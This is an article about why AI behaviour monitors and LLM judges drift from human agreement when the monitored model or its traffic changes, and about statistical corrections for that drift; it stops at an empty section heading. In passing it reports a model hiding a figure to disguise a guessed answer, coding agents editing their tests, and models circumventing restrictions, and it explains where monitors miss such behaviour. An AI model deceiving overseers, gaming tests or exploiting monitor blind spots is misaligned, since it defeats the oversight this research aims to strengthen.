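# Drift in AI behaviour monitors when the monitored model or its traffic changes

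## How a monitor is checked against people, and why the result belongs to the traffic it was measured on

An AI behaviour monitor is an automated system that reads the outputs, actions or internal states of an AI model (the monitored model) and flags a specified kind of behaviour, such as giving help with a dangerous request or, for a coding agent, editing the tests it should pass. Developers use monitors because a deployed model produces far more text than people can read. A monitor may be a text classifier trained for one purpose, a judge (a general language model that scores text against written instructions), or a probe (a small classifier trained on the monitored model's internal activations instead of its text).

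Monitors make mistakes, so a developer compares a monitor with people before relying on it. Trained readers apply a written standard to a sample of items, the monitor scores the same items, and the developer reports the agreement, which is the share of items on which the two verdicts match. Agreement is usually measured once, on one version of the monitored model and one stream of conversations or agent runs (the traffic), which reflects particular users, purposes and tools. Developers update models and users change their habits, so a monitor that agreed well with people in spring may agree with them less by autumn, even if the monitor itself has not changed.

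Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this judge drift and define it as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human policy as the stream of cases changes. The name is ambiguous, since other papers use it for a change in the judge itself, such as a new model version or a reworded prompt. The terms "loss of agreement" and "judge change" distinguish the two. Kleinkop and colleagues also point out that strong agreement on a fixed benchmark does not imply that the agreement will last after deployment; much of the reason is arithmetic.

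### A typical validation

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable dynamics in AI models, checks its judge against people in a fairly representative way. Six annotators each labelled 30 model responses, deciding whether each response was an instance of a given rubric violation. Two annotators labelled every response, so together the six covered 90. The judge labelled the same 90 responses and agreed with the annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, while the annotators agreed with one another in 88.9% of 90 comparisons. The paper concludes that its judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other.

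This work is careful by the field's standards because it includes a human baseline, without which the 86.7% would be hard to interpret. But ninety responses is a small sample. Sampling error alone could move the figure by roughly five to seven points in either direction, depending on how independent two readings of the same response are.

*Balanced Accuracy* (by Collot, Fraser and colleagues, most of them at Meta, 2025) describes a good "golden set", the prompts, responses and trusted labels that a developer keeps for grading judges. Ideally it holds equal numbers of good and bad items. It should also contain responses from several models, since a judge may have biases tied to one of them. Real golden sets are seldom balanced, because nobody knows the labels while putting the set together, violations are rare and expensive to find, and throwing away surplus harmless items wastes labels that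 somebody has paid for. Several of the usual scores depend on how unbalanced the set is.

### The quantities

For now, we treat the human label as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do the same in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assuming that people either agree or settle disagreements by a fixed protocol.

The base rate is the share of items in the traffic that are truly bad. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of bad items that the monitor flags. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, and it is what a reviewer working through a queue of flags actually experiences. With π for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

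flag rate = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

precision = Se × π / flag rate

agreement = Se × π + Sp × (1 − π)

The formulas for flag rate and precision are standard in medicine, where a diagnostic test takes the place of the monitor and the prevalence of a disease takes the place of the base rate. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* derives them in a few lines.

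Kappa is agreement corrected for luck. Two labellers who both say "harmless" nearly all the time will coincide nearly all the time, whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa subtracts that:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if each labeller gave verdicts at random, at their own usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *AdversaBench* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, uses one common convention, which calls values above 0.8 strong and values from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate. *EUDAIMONIA* uses a different convention and calls its judge's kappa of 0.71 substantial.

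### Agreement as an average over traffic

Write m(x) for the monitor's verdict on an item x, h(x) for the human label, and P for the distribution from which the items come. Then agreement is

A(P) = E over x from P of 1{m(x) = h(x)}

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the two verdicts coincide and 0 if they do not. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, set up the problem of a deployed safety classifier in almost these terms, and add that the traffic distribution is not stationary, which makes agreement a function of time.

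Each item combines what the users and tools supplied with what the monitored model did with it. So P depends on both the traffic and how the model tends to behave, and four things in the formula can change.

The model's outputs can change even when users send the same requests, because a new version writes in a different style or fails in ways the old one did not. The traffic can change while the model stays fixed, as when new customers arrive, sessions get longer, someone connects a new tool or a new attack spreads. The monitor can change because a vendor replaces the model behind a judge or a developer edits its prompt. The human standard can change because someone rewrites the policy or raters gradually interpret the old one more strictly. Changes in the model or traffic affect P, but not the monitor m or the human standard h, so they reduce agreement without anyone at the developer having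 altered the monitor.

Validating a monitor estimates A for the distribution the sample came from. Applying that estimate to any other distribution requires an assumption about what stays the same. A golden set with extra violations mixed in has this problem from the first day, because its distribution never matched that of the live traffic.

### The same monitor with rarer misbehaviour

Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and 5% of the traffic is bad. Then a wave of abuse ends, and that share falls to 0.5%. Neither the bad items nor the harmless ones look any different, and the monitor still flags the same share of each.

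| Per 100,000 items | Base rate 5% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, flagged | 4,500 | 450 |
| Bad, missed | 500 | 50 |
| Harmless, flagged | 1,900 | 1,990 |
| Harmless, unflagged | 93,100 | 97,510 |
| Agreement | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Precision | 70% | 18% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Raw agreement goes up slightly, but the people reading the flags would find the monitor much worse, since seven flags in ten used to be real and now fewer than two in ten are. Bad items have become ten times rarer, while the number of harmless items, which produce the false flags, has hardly changed. Kappa falls because agreement by chance has risen from 89.2% to 97.1%, so the monitor's 98.0% is now less than a point above chance. At the lower base rate, a monitor that never flags anything would agree with people on 99.5% of items, which is more than the working monitor does.

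*AdversaBench* traces the combination of high agreement and low kappa to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti, who called it a paradox. The combination is common in current work on language models. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts checked annotations that were nearly all correct; they agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found four studies with fewer than 14% positive labels in which raw agreement exceeded 85% while Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of labellers, stayed below 0.45. It adds that when positive labels are this rare and there are only 100 texts, changing a single label can shift alpha dramatically. Raw agreement and kappa can also rank datasets in opposite order. Sandoval and Topcu compared a judge built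 on GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, with the human labels of two safety datasets. They report raw agreement of 92.0% and a kappa of 0.838 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 93.0% and 0.766 on WildGuardMix.

Researchers disagree about how to report agreement when most verdicts are negative. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa because most verdicts were expected to be negative and it regards kappa as robust to imbalance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement, on the grounds that kappa can fall or become unstable when nearly every answer is "no". Kappa correctly gives a monitor that never flags anything a score of zero, while raw agreement hides that failure. But a kappa measured at one base rate is a poor guide to kappa at another, as the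 table shows. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* adds a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus one. This avoids the misleadingly low values but has the same weakness as raw agreement. In the example, it would be 0.96 for the working monitor and 0.99 for the one that never flags.

Collot and colleagues would drop agreement measures for this purpose and use Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J stays at 0.88 in both columns of the table. They make a good case for it. When a judge estimates how often two models misbehave, the difference it measures equals the true difference multiplied by J, so a judge with a higher J preserves more of the true difference. One of their cases uses a golden set of 1,000 items with 83 violations. Judge A missed 20 of them and raised 133 false flags, while Judge B missed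 36 and raised 69. B has higher raw agreement, 90% to 85%, and higher precision, but A has a higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. Which judge is better still depends on the job. A team that can read only a limited number of flags a day might well choose B, and J doesn't help with that choice because it weights the two error rates equally. It is safer to publish sensitivity, specificity and base rate separately, so that anyone can recompute the other measures for their own traffic, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same there.

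### The same monitor with another kind of misbehaviour

That proviso fails more often than the textbook treatment suggests. Collot and colleagues describe sensitivity and specificity as stable across datasets with different class ratios. This is true by construction as long as the bad items remain the same sort, and so do the harmless ones. But sensitivity is an average over all the kinds of misbehaviour in the traffic.

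Suppose the monitor catches 95% of bad items of a familiar kind and 40% of a new kind. When nine in ten bad items are familiar, its sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895, close to the 0.90 in the validation report. When the new kind grows to half of all bad items, sensitivity falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675. The share of bad items the monitor misses has roughly tripled, from 10.5% to 32.5%, even though it detects each kind as well as before.

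A fall in the monitor's sensitivity is hard to see in its overall figures. With a base rate of 2% and specificity still at 0.98, raw agreement drops from 97.8% to 97.4%, a change well within the margin of error of any ordinary labelled sample. The flag rate drops from 3.75% to 3.31%, which on a dashboard looks like a small improvement in the model's behaviour. Sandoval and Topcu describe the same problem in classifiers that block harmful exchanges, where missed harm is recorded as passed traffic and does not change the block count.

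Published validations suggest that the differences between kinds are often large. The study of replies to users who show signs of psychosis measured its judges against a human consensus and found overall kappas of 0.56 for Kimi, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.75 for Gemini. On single criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 (Kimi) to 1.00 (Gemini). Some of that spread comes from differences between the judges, but an overall kappa that combines such criteria will depend on which ones the traffic exercises. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, has a clearer case because the judge stayed the same. That judge, built on Claude Opus 4.6, reached a kappa of 0.78 when validating medical concepts and 0.24 when the researchers had perturbed the concepts. A changed share of positive labels might account for part of that fall, since kappa depends on that share as well as on the judge's accuracy.

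Medical researchers have known since the 1970s that a test's accuracy can vary with the population it is used on, which they call the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain it with a hidden quantity such as true blood glucose. A person has the disease if the quantity is above a threshold, but the test measures it with some error and so misclassifies people near the threshold. Its sensitivity and specificity are therefore poor in a population with many borderline cases and excellent in one made up of the very ill and the very healthy. In their simulation, the two measures varied by 30% as prevalence changed. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

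Their example of a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection applies easily to monitors. One report evaluates the test on 40 infected hospital patients and 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another evaluates it in the general population, and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If one patient in ten is infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first report's figures and 50% by the second's. A golden set of blatant violations and plainly innocent conversations resembles the hospital study, because it leaves out the cases in between, which are common in live traffic.

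### Correcting a measured rate with known error rates

Developers often want a monitor's results to show how common a behaviour is, more than they want verdicts on single items. They want to know how many conversations contained the behaviour this week and whether that is more than last week. The raw flag rate is a poor estimate of the true rate. In the first worked example, the true rate fell tenfold, but the flag rate fell only from 6.4% to 2.4% because most of the remaining flags were false.

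Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, for screening tests. The flag rate is a known function of the true rate, so one can invert it. Expanding the formula above gives

flag rate = (Se + Sp − 1) × π + (1 − Sp)

and solving for π gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula's denominator is Youden's J. Lee and colleagues apply the formula to language-model judges, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), and both estimate sensitivity and specificity on a human-labelled calibration set. In the example, the formula gives the correct rate exactly, (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 0.5%, even though the labels were collected when the base rate was 5%.

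With the Rogan-Gladen formula, the labelled sample need not contain the same share of bad items as the traffic, so a developer can collect bad items deliberately and reuse the labels for months. The formula assumes that the monitor's error rates on good and on bad items are the same in the sample and the traffic. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and defend it by noting that the judge and its prompt are the same in both places. In their simulation, they held the true rate of correct answers at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while the alternatives that use labels all gave wrong results when the two rates differed.

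But an identical judge and prompt do not guarantee the assumption, because they fix only m, and sensitivity also depends on the kinds of bad item in P. In the second worked example, sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.675 although the prompt never changed. If the true rate there is 2%, the flag rate is 0.02 × 0.675 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.31%. A developer who still has 0.90 on file computes (0.0331 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 and reports 1.5%, whereas the real sensitivity would have given 2%. The report misses a quarter of the misbehaviour, all of it the new kind, which the developer most needs to hear about.

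An error in specificity distorts the estimate even more when bad items are rare. If sensitivity really is 0.90 but specificity has slipped from 0.98 to 0.97, the flag rate at a true rate of 2% is 4.74% and the correction returns 3.1%. This one-point error in specificity distorts the estimate more than the twenty-two-point error in sensitivity did, because harmless items make up 98% of the traffic.

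Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, say that the error rates must be transportable to the main study, and that a lack of suitable information about these rates is perhaps the largest barrier to using the method. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant women tested for HIV in East Africa were positive, or 5.3%. Correcting with a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969 lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people in a separate validation study.

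Reviews of AI systems now rely on samples of a similar size. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to count similar pairs among the comments of different reviewers on 82 papers. It estimated the classifier's sensitivity from 70 labelled pairs (61 classified correctly) and its specificity from 94 (91 correctly), then corrected the count by assuming that both rates held across all 65,704 pairs. The paper lists this assumption as a limitation. Its confidence intervals account for the small size of the labelled set, but they cannot account for any difference in kind between the 164 labelled pairs and the rest.

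A negative estimate from the formula can be a warning of drift. A monitor with a specificity of 0.98 should flag at least 2% of any traffic, even if every item is harmless. If it flags only 1.8%, the estimate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets negative estimates to zero, which is reasonable for reporting. Edwards and colleagues treat them as evidence that the assumed error rates may not apply to this population, which is more useful to a developer watching for drift. Sampling noise can also produce a small negative estimate, so a single week's negative result is weak evidence.

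### Correcting it with a labelled sample of the same traffic

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take another route, which dispenses with sensitivity and specificity. Run the monitor over everything and take its mean verdict. Then draw a sample, have people label it, and compute how far the human labels differ from the monitor's verdicts on average. Add the difference:

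estimated rate = mean of m over all items + mean of (h − m) over the labelled sample

At a true rate of 2% and a flag rate of 3.31%, the mean gap in a large enough sample is −1.31 points, and adding it to the flag rate gives 2%, however the monitor's sensitivity has changed. The method doesn't assume that the monitor is accurate. A better monitor only narrows the confidence interval, sometimes by a lot. Angelopoulos and colleagues, for example, needed 189 labelled images with a classifier's predictions, and 449 without them, to reject the hypothesis that at most a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

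The correction depends instead on the sample. In its basic form, it requires the labelled and unlabelled items to come from the same distribution, with the same base rate. Lee and colleagues state a slightly weaker requirement, that the gap between human label and monitor verdict stays the same. Old labels fail to meet even this weaker requirement. The table below applies both corrections to the two worked examples, using labels from before the change.

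| What changed after labelling | True rate now | Rogan-Gladen, old labels | Prediction-powered, old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate fell from 5% to 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| New kind grew from 10% to 50% of bad items | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

When only the base rate changes, Rogan-Gladen is exact and the prediction-powered estimate is twice the true value. When the mix of misbehaviour changes, both are wrong by about the same amount, and only labels from the new traffic will help. Angelopoulos and colleagues address the base-rate problem with a variant of the prediction-powered estimate built for shifts in class frequency. They used it to count plankton in about 330,000 underwater images from 2014 using labels from 2013, although the frequency of plankton relative to other debris had changed between the two years. The variant assumes that images within each class look the same from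 one year to the next, which is the same kind of assumption that Rogan-Gladen makes.

Fresh random samples contain few bad items when the behaviour is rare. At a base rate of 0.5%, only two or three of 500 random items will be bad, and the basic prediction-powered method can then give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. At a 5% base rate, 500 labels alone estimate the rate with a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point, and adding the monitor from the example reduces this to 0.7. At 0.5%, the standard error is 0.3 points with the labels alone and 0.6 with the monitor added, because the monitor's false flags outnumber the bad items and its verdicts add more noise than they remove. A refinement called PPI++ weights the monitor's verdicts to minimise the variance. Here the weight is about 0.18, and the result is barely better than the human labels alone.

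Neither correction works if people have labelled only the flagged items. Those labels are the easiest to collect because reviewers read flagged items anyway, but they can be used to calculate only the monitor's precision, not how many cases it missed.

### One model's labels applied to another

Under the assumption behind Rogan-Gladen, one could label the outputs of one monitored model, estimate the judge's error rates, and apply them to the next model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. Two judges marked the answers of two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Because the questions have known answers, Fiedler could compute each judge's error rates separately for each model.

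In biology they differed widely. The judge built on Mistral Large had a J of 0.382 on Qwen's answers and 0.094 on Gemma's, the latter barely better than guessing. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with a shared calibration set put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49, so the correction made a wrong answer worse and made it look reliable. This happened because the correction divides by J, which magnifies any mismatch in error rates, especially when J is small. Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels recovered the right direction but overshot, putting Gemma 14.9 points ahead.

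Sharing a calibration looked much safer beforehand for mathematics, because J was 0.397 for Gemma and 0.516 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The two models were only 0.3 points apart, but shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. A developer can therefore find no significant difference in error rates and still be misled. For this reason, Fiedler treats J and its difference between models as warning signals and declines to give a value at which sharing becomes safe.

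These results come from two weak judges marking two models' exam answers, so the failures may differ in size for a monitor with a J of 0.88, but the mechanism is the same. Fiedler advises estimating the judge's quality for each model before sharing any labels, which uses up part of the saving from sharing. Once someone has shown that a judge's error rates are stable across a given set of models, later evaluations of those models can share labels, but a newly released model would need its own check first.

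## A newer model in front of the same text-reading judge

A developer who upgrades the monitored model and keeps the judge is applying error rates measured on one model's text to another's, which Fiedler warns against.

The new model's misbehaviour may be harder to spot than the old one's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model the company released in July, describes a multiple-choice question on which the model's own answer, 3,300, was not among the options. The model guessed which option the answer key listed as correct and presented a calculation that seemed to lead to it. In its private reasoning, it had worked out that a detailed figure for liabilities would make the answer look inconsistent, so it left the figure out. A judge that reads only the final answer does not see the figure that would expose the guess. If an older model made the same kind of guess but left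 the contradiction visible in its answer, a catch rate estimated from that model's labelled answers would overstate how many of the new model's guesses the judge catches.

Style can also change while conduct stays the same. Anthropic's review of training transcripts had found that the reasoning of Mythos 5, another Claude model, drifted into dense, illegible notation. Anthropic saw no clear sign of this in Opus 5. A judge that reads reasoning would therefore find Opus 5 easier to follow, regardless of how either model behaved.

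The new model may also be more closely related to the judge than the old one was, through a shared model family or shared training data. Several experiments have measured the effect of this relatedness. But a judge that is less capable than the model is still a problem, even if the two are unrelated.

### When the model is more accurate than its judge

A judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own can give a better model a lower score. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets those 80 right and 10 more. The judge gives A 95 marks, for the 80 answers that both have right and the 15 that both have wrong. It gives B only 90, because it marks B's answer wrong wherever B is right and the judge is not.

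Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always happens when the models correctly answer every question the judge gets right. Real models miss some of those questions. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark correctly, and when the researchers used its answers to rank ten leading models of 2024, the order was badly distorted but not fully reversed.

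High agreement with people does not guarantee that a judge will rank models correctly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with agreement r can overstate or understate a model's average score by up to 1 − r. The *EUDAIMONIA* judge, at 86.7% agreement, could in the worst case score one model 13 points too high and the next 13 points too low. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so ranking them reliably without further assumptions would require agreement above 99% on each model.

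Human labels for the new model remove the bias, and the judge can then help reduce the number of labels needed. The theorem establishes how large this reduction can be under the following assumptions. Each item has a true yes-or-no score, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict. People label a random sample of the new model's items, while the judge scores as many others as the developer likes. The method for combining the labels and verdicts must be unbiased, and it may not use any knowledge of which prompts are harder to judge.

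Under these conditions no method does better than prediction-powered inference with the best weight on the judge's verdicts. Each human label is then worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between human labels and verdicts. Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own average score. On exam questions that score is the model's accuracy, so the condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model. A label is then worth at most two, and the judge saves at most half of the labels, however many items it scores.

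For a behaviour monitor, the model's average score is the share of its items that are harmless. The condition then means that the monitor makes at least as many errors as there are bad items. Its errors are misses and false flags, and the bad items are misses and true flags, so this is the same as saying that at least half of its flags are false. For a monitor that does better than chance, the bound follows in a couple of lines. With π for the base rate,

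ρ² = (precision − π) / (1 − π) × (sensitivity − flag rate) / (1 − flag rate)

The first fraction is never larger than the precision, which is at most one half, and the second is never larger than 1.

Suppose the monitor in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, now monitors a new model that misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one.

| | Old model, 5% bad | New model, 0.5% bad |
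|---|---|---|
| Monitor's error rate | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Share of flags that are false | 30% | 82% |
| ρ² | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Labels that match 1,000 without the monitor | 386 | 838 |

The monitor now saves 16% of the labels, down from 61%, although its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. A rarer behaviour also takes more labels to measure. The developer would need about 8,800 labels, up from 386, to estimate the new rate with the same relative precision as the old one. The new model's low rate of misbehaviour is enough to cause both changes, even if the judge is as capable as the model it watches.

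Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings in labels for real judges. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, a label used with the judge was worth more than two labels without it only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, the value stayed below two for every model GPT-4 judged. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the value stayed below two for models as good as the judge. The theorem doesn't depend on these models, which are now old, but how often its condition holds for current pairs of judge and model has to be measured.

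The limit doesn't apply when spotting a fault is much easier than avoiding it. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the bound rises from 2 to 2/ε. For example, a monitor that checks whether a coding agent has edited its tests can compare the files before and after. If the monitor has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.999, and the agent edits tests in 5% of runs, then ρ² is 0.97 and 30 labels are in theory as useful as 1,000. Dorner and colleagues make the same exception for tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator.

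The theorem also assumes that the items people label are chosen at random. In the 0.5% base rate example, a developer with 500 labels could instead label 150 flagged items and 350 unflagged ones, then weight the results to match the traffic. In theory, this makes each label as informative as about five random ones. But the 350 unflagged items would include a missed case only about one time in six, so the estimated number of misses would usually be zero. That estimate is a poor basis for trusting the monitor on a new model, where missed cases are the main worry.

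### Judges that score their relatives

A new model can resemble its judge because it learned from the judge's writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training so that the copies would not already have another chatbot's habits. The three teacher models then judged pairs of the students' answers to questions from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

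The preference leakage score measures by what percentage a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers. If each of two students wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other's, the score is 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with the Mistral students and 27.9% with the Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%, so a shared history doesn't always produce a bias.

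The team varied the relationship between judge and student, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. When a student's output was used to train a further student, the original teachers still favoured that new student, with scores of 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions of the test. The score fell to 8.9% when the judge was another model from the teacher's series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when the judge came from an older series by the same company. Training students on the teachers' preferences between pairs of answers gave a score of 5.2%, far lower than training them to copy the teachers' answers. When the students learned partly from other data, the score rose with the teacher's share of the mixture, and the researchers found no threshold below which it vanished.

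The judges didn't seem to recognise their students. They did about as well as guessing when asked to identify them, while a small classifier trained to do so told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Some of the preference came from surface features. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT and Gemini pair, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

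A leakage score compares two judges, so it can't show which is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also used comparisons that people had labelled, in which one of the two answers came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model's answer more often than the other answer, and the gap between the two error rates was 17.8 percentage points. Changing the judge's prompt didn't reduce the gap (18.3 points), but correcting its scores with a held-out set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

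This evidence is about judging which of two answers is better, which is quite different from flagging misbehaviour. The leakage was smallest on mathematics and larger on writing and programming, where more than one answer can be good. Many rules about conduct are also open to interpretation, so some effect on monitors seems likely. A developer who buys a model from another company would have trouble predicting that effect, because few companies disclose what they trained on.

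A judge may also favour its own family without deliberate copying. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the open models Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from all four families compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. No judge scored its own text.

Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias towards its own model family by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Each judge gave its own family's answers more support than the other three judges did on average, from 3.4 points more for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The average gap was 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Qwen's answers, for example, received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Comparing a judge's support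 for its own family with its support for other families makes Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

When a judge scores a new model above the old one, the new model may likewise be better or just more familiar to the judge. Having a second judge from another model family score the same text can hint at which. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) recommends comparing the judge's scores with trusted reference judgements, which separates real quality from favouritism more directly. Awuni and colleagues did a similar check with human labels. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs of answers, and controlling for their verdicts left the family effect almost unchanged. The annotators' kappa was only 0.48, so small differences in quality could still have gone unnoticed.

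Familiarity appears to explain much of the preference. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and adjusting for this shrank the family effect by 61%. The researchers call this a description, not proof of a cause.

The 6.7 points may not apply to today's leading models, because the judges were fairly weak. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and the panel matched the human consensus only 57.1% of the time. Studies also disagree about which families' judges favour their own models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges do and that Llama and Mistral judges do not, but Awuni and colleagues found a small preference in Llama. A developer would have to measure the effect for the particular judge and model.

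### Anthropic's audit of successive Claude models

Anthropic uses Claude models to judge each new Claude model before release. In its automated behavioural audit, an investigator model tests the new model in simulated situations, posing as its users and inventing or supplying tools. A separate judge then scores the transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour. For Opus 5, the audit ran about 3,200 sessions per model, from about 1,600 scenarios. The investigators were a Mythos model and a version of Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and the judge was Mythos 5.

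Anthropic says that the scores depend on the choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. That comparison depends on the judge making similar errors on each model. A judge that misses half of each model's deception can still rank the models correctly.

The audit changes between releases, so scores copied from an older system card would be hard to compare with new ones. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, the audit had 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary. The Opus 5 card compares the new model with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, with the same number of sessions for each, which suggests that Anthropic ran the older models through the current audit. In describing the method, Anthropic doesn't say outright that Mythos 5 rescored them all. Whether it did matters most for small differences, such as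 the "slight regression" in overall misaligned behaviour that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1 in September.

Because the same judge scored every model, a change of judge can't explain a difference in scores, though a loss of agreement on the newer model's text still could. Opus 5 scored better than Mythos 5 on most measures. If Mythos 5 did judge its own sessions, simple self-preference can't explain that result, because it would have favoured Mythos 5. A general preference for Claude models would partly cancel out in a comparison among four of them, though some may be closer to the judge than others.

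Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both include a test for self-preference. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, the test measures whether a model rates a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Haiku 4.5, an older model, showed a measurable bias, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

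This is reassuring about the effect of Claude's name. But Li and colleagues found a preference in judges that couldn't identify their students, and Awuni and colleagues linked the preference they found to how predictable the text was. A test that changes only the stated author would miss both effects, because the text stays the same. The results also apply only to the models tested. The contents of the Opus 5 card list no self-preference test, although its audit relied on a newer judge.

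*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects more broadly that the evaluators come largely from the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but it does not call the model unsafe.

The Opus 5 card gives some support to this objection. In the review of training transcripts, tools built on Opus 4.8 summarised about 1.5 million episodes, and various Claude models read roughly 400 transcripts in full. A person then examined the noteworthy claims. That human check can catch a false alarm, but it won't find misbehaviour that all the Claude models overlooked. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 5, so some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic.

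The same issue affects Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Claude. The company reports that Opus 5 gets around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5, with attempts in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The comparison holds only if the monitor catches the same share of attempts by each model.

Fiedler, Li and colleagues, and Awuni and colleagues all compared different models at one point in time, so their results don't show how far a judge's error rates usually move between one release and the next. A developer could measure this by keeping one judge fixed and having people label fresh transcripts from each successive model without seeing the judge's verdicts. Fifty transcripts of real misbehaviour from each version would be enough for a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 67.5% to be statistically significant about four times in five. People would have to find those transcripts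 without relying on the judge, which is slow in live traffic but easier in an audit whose scenarios provoke misbehaviour.

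## Fine-tuning the monitored model under a classifier that reads its internal states

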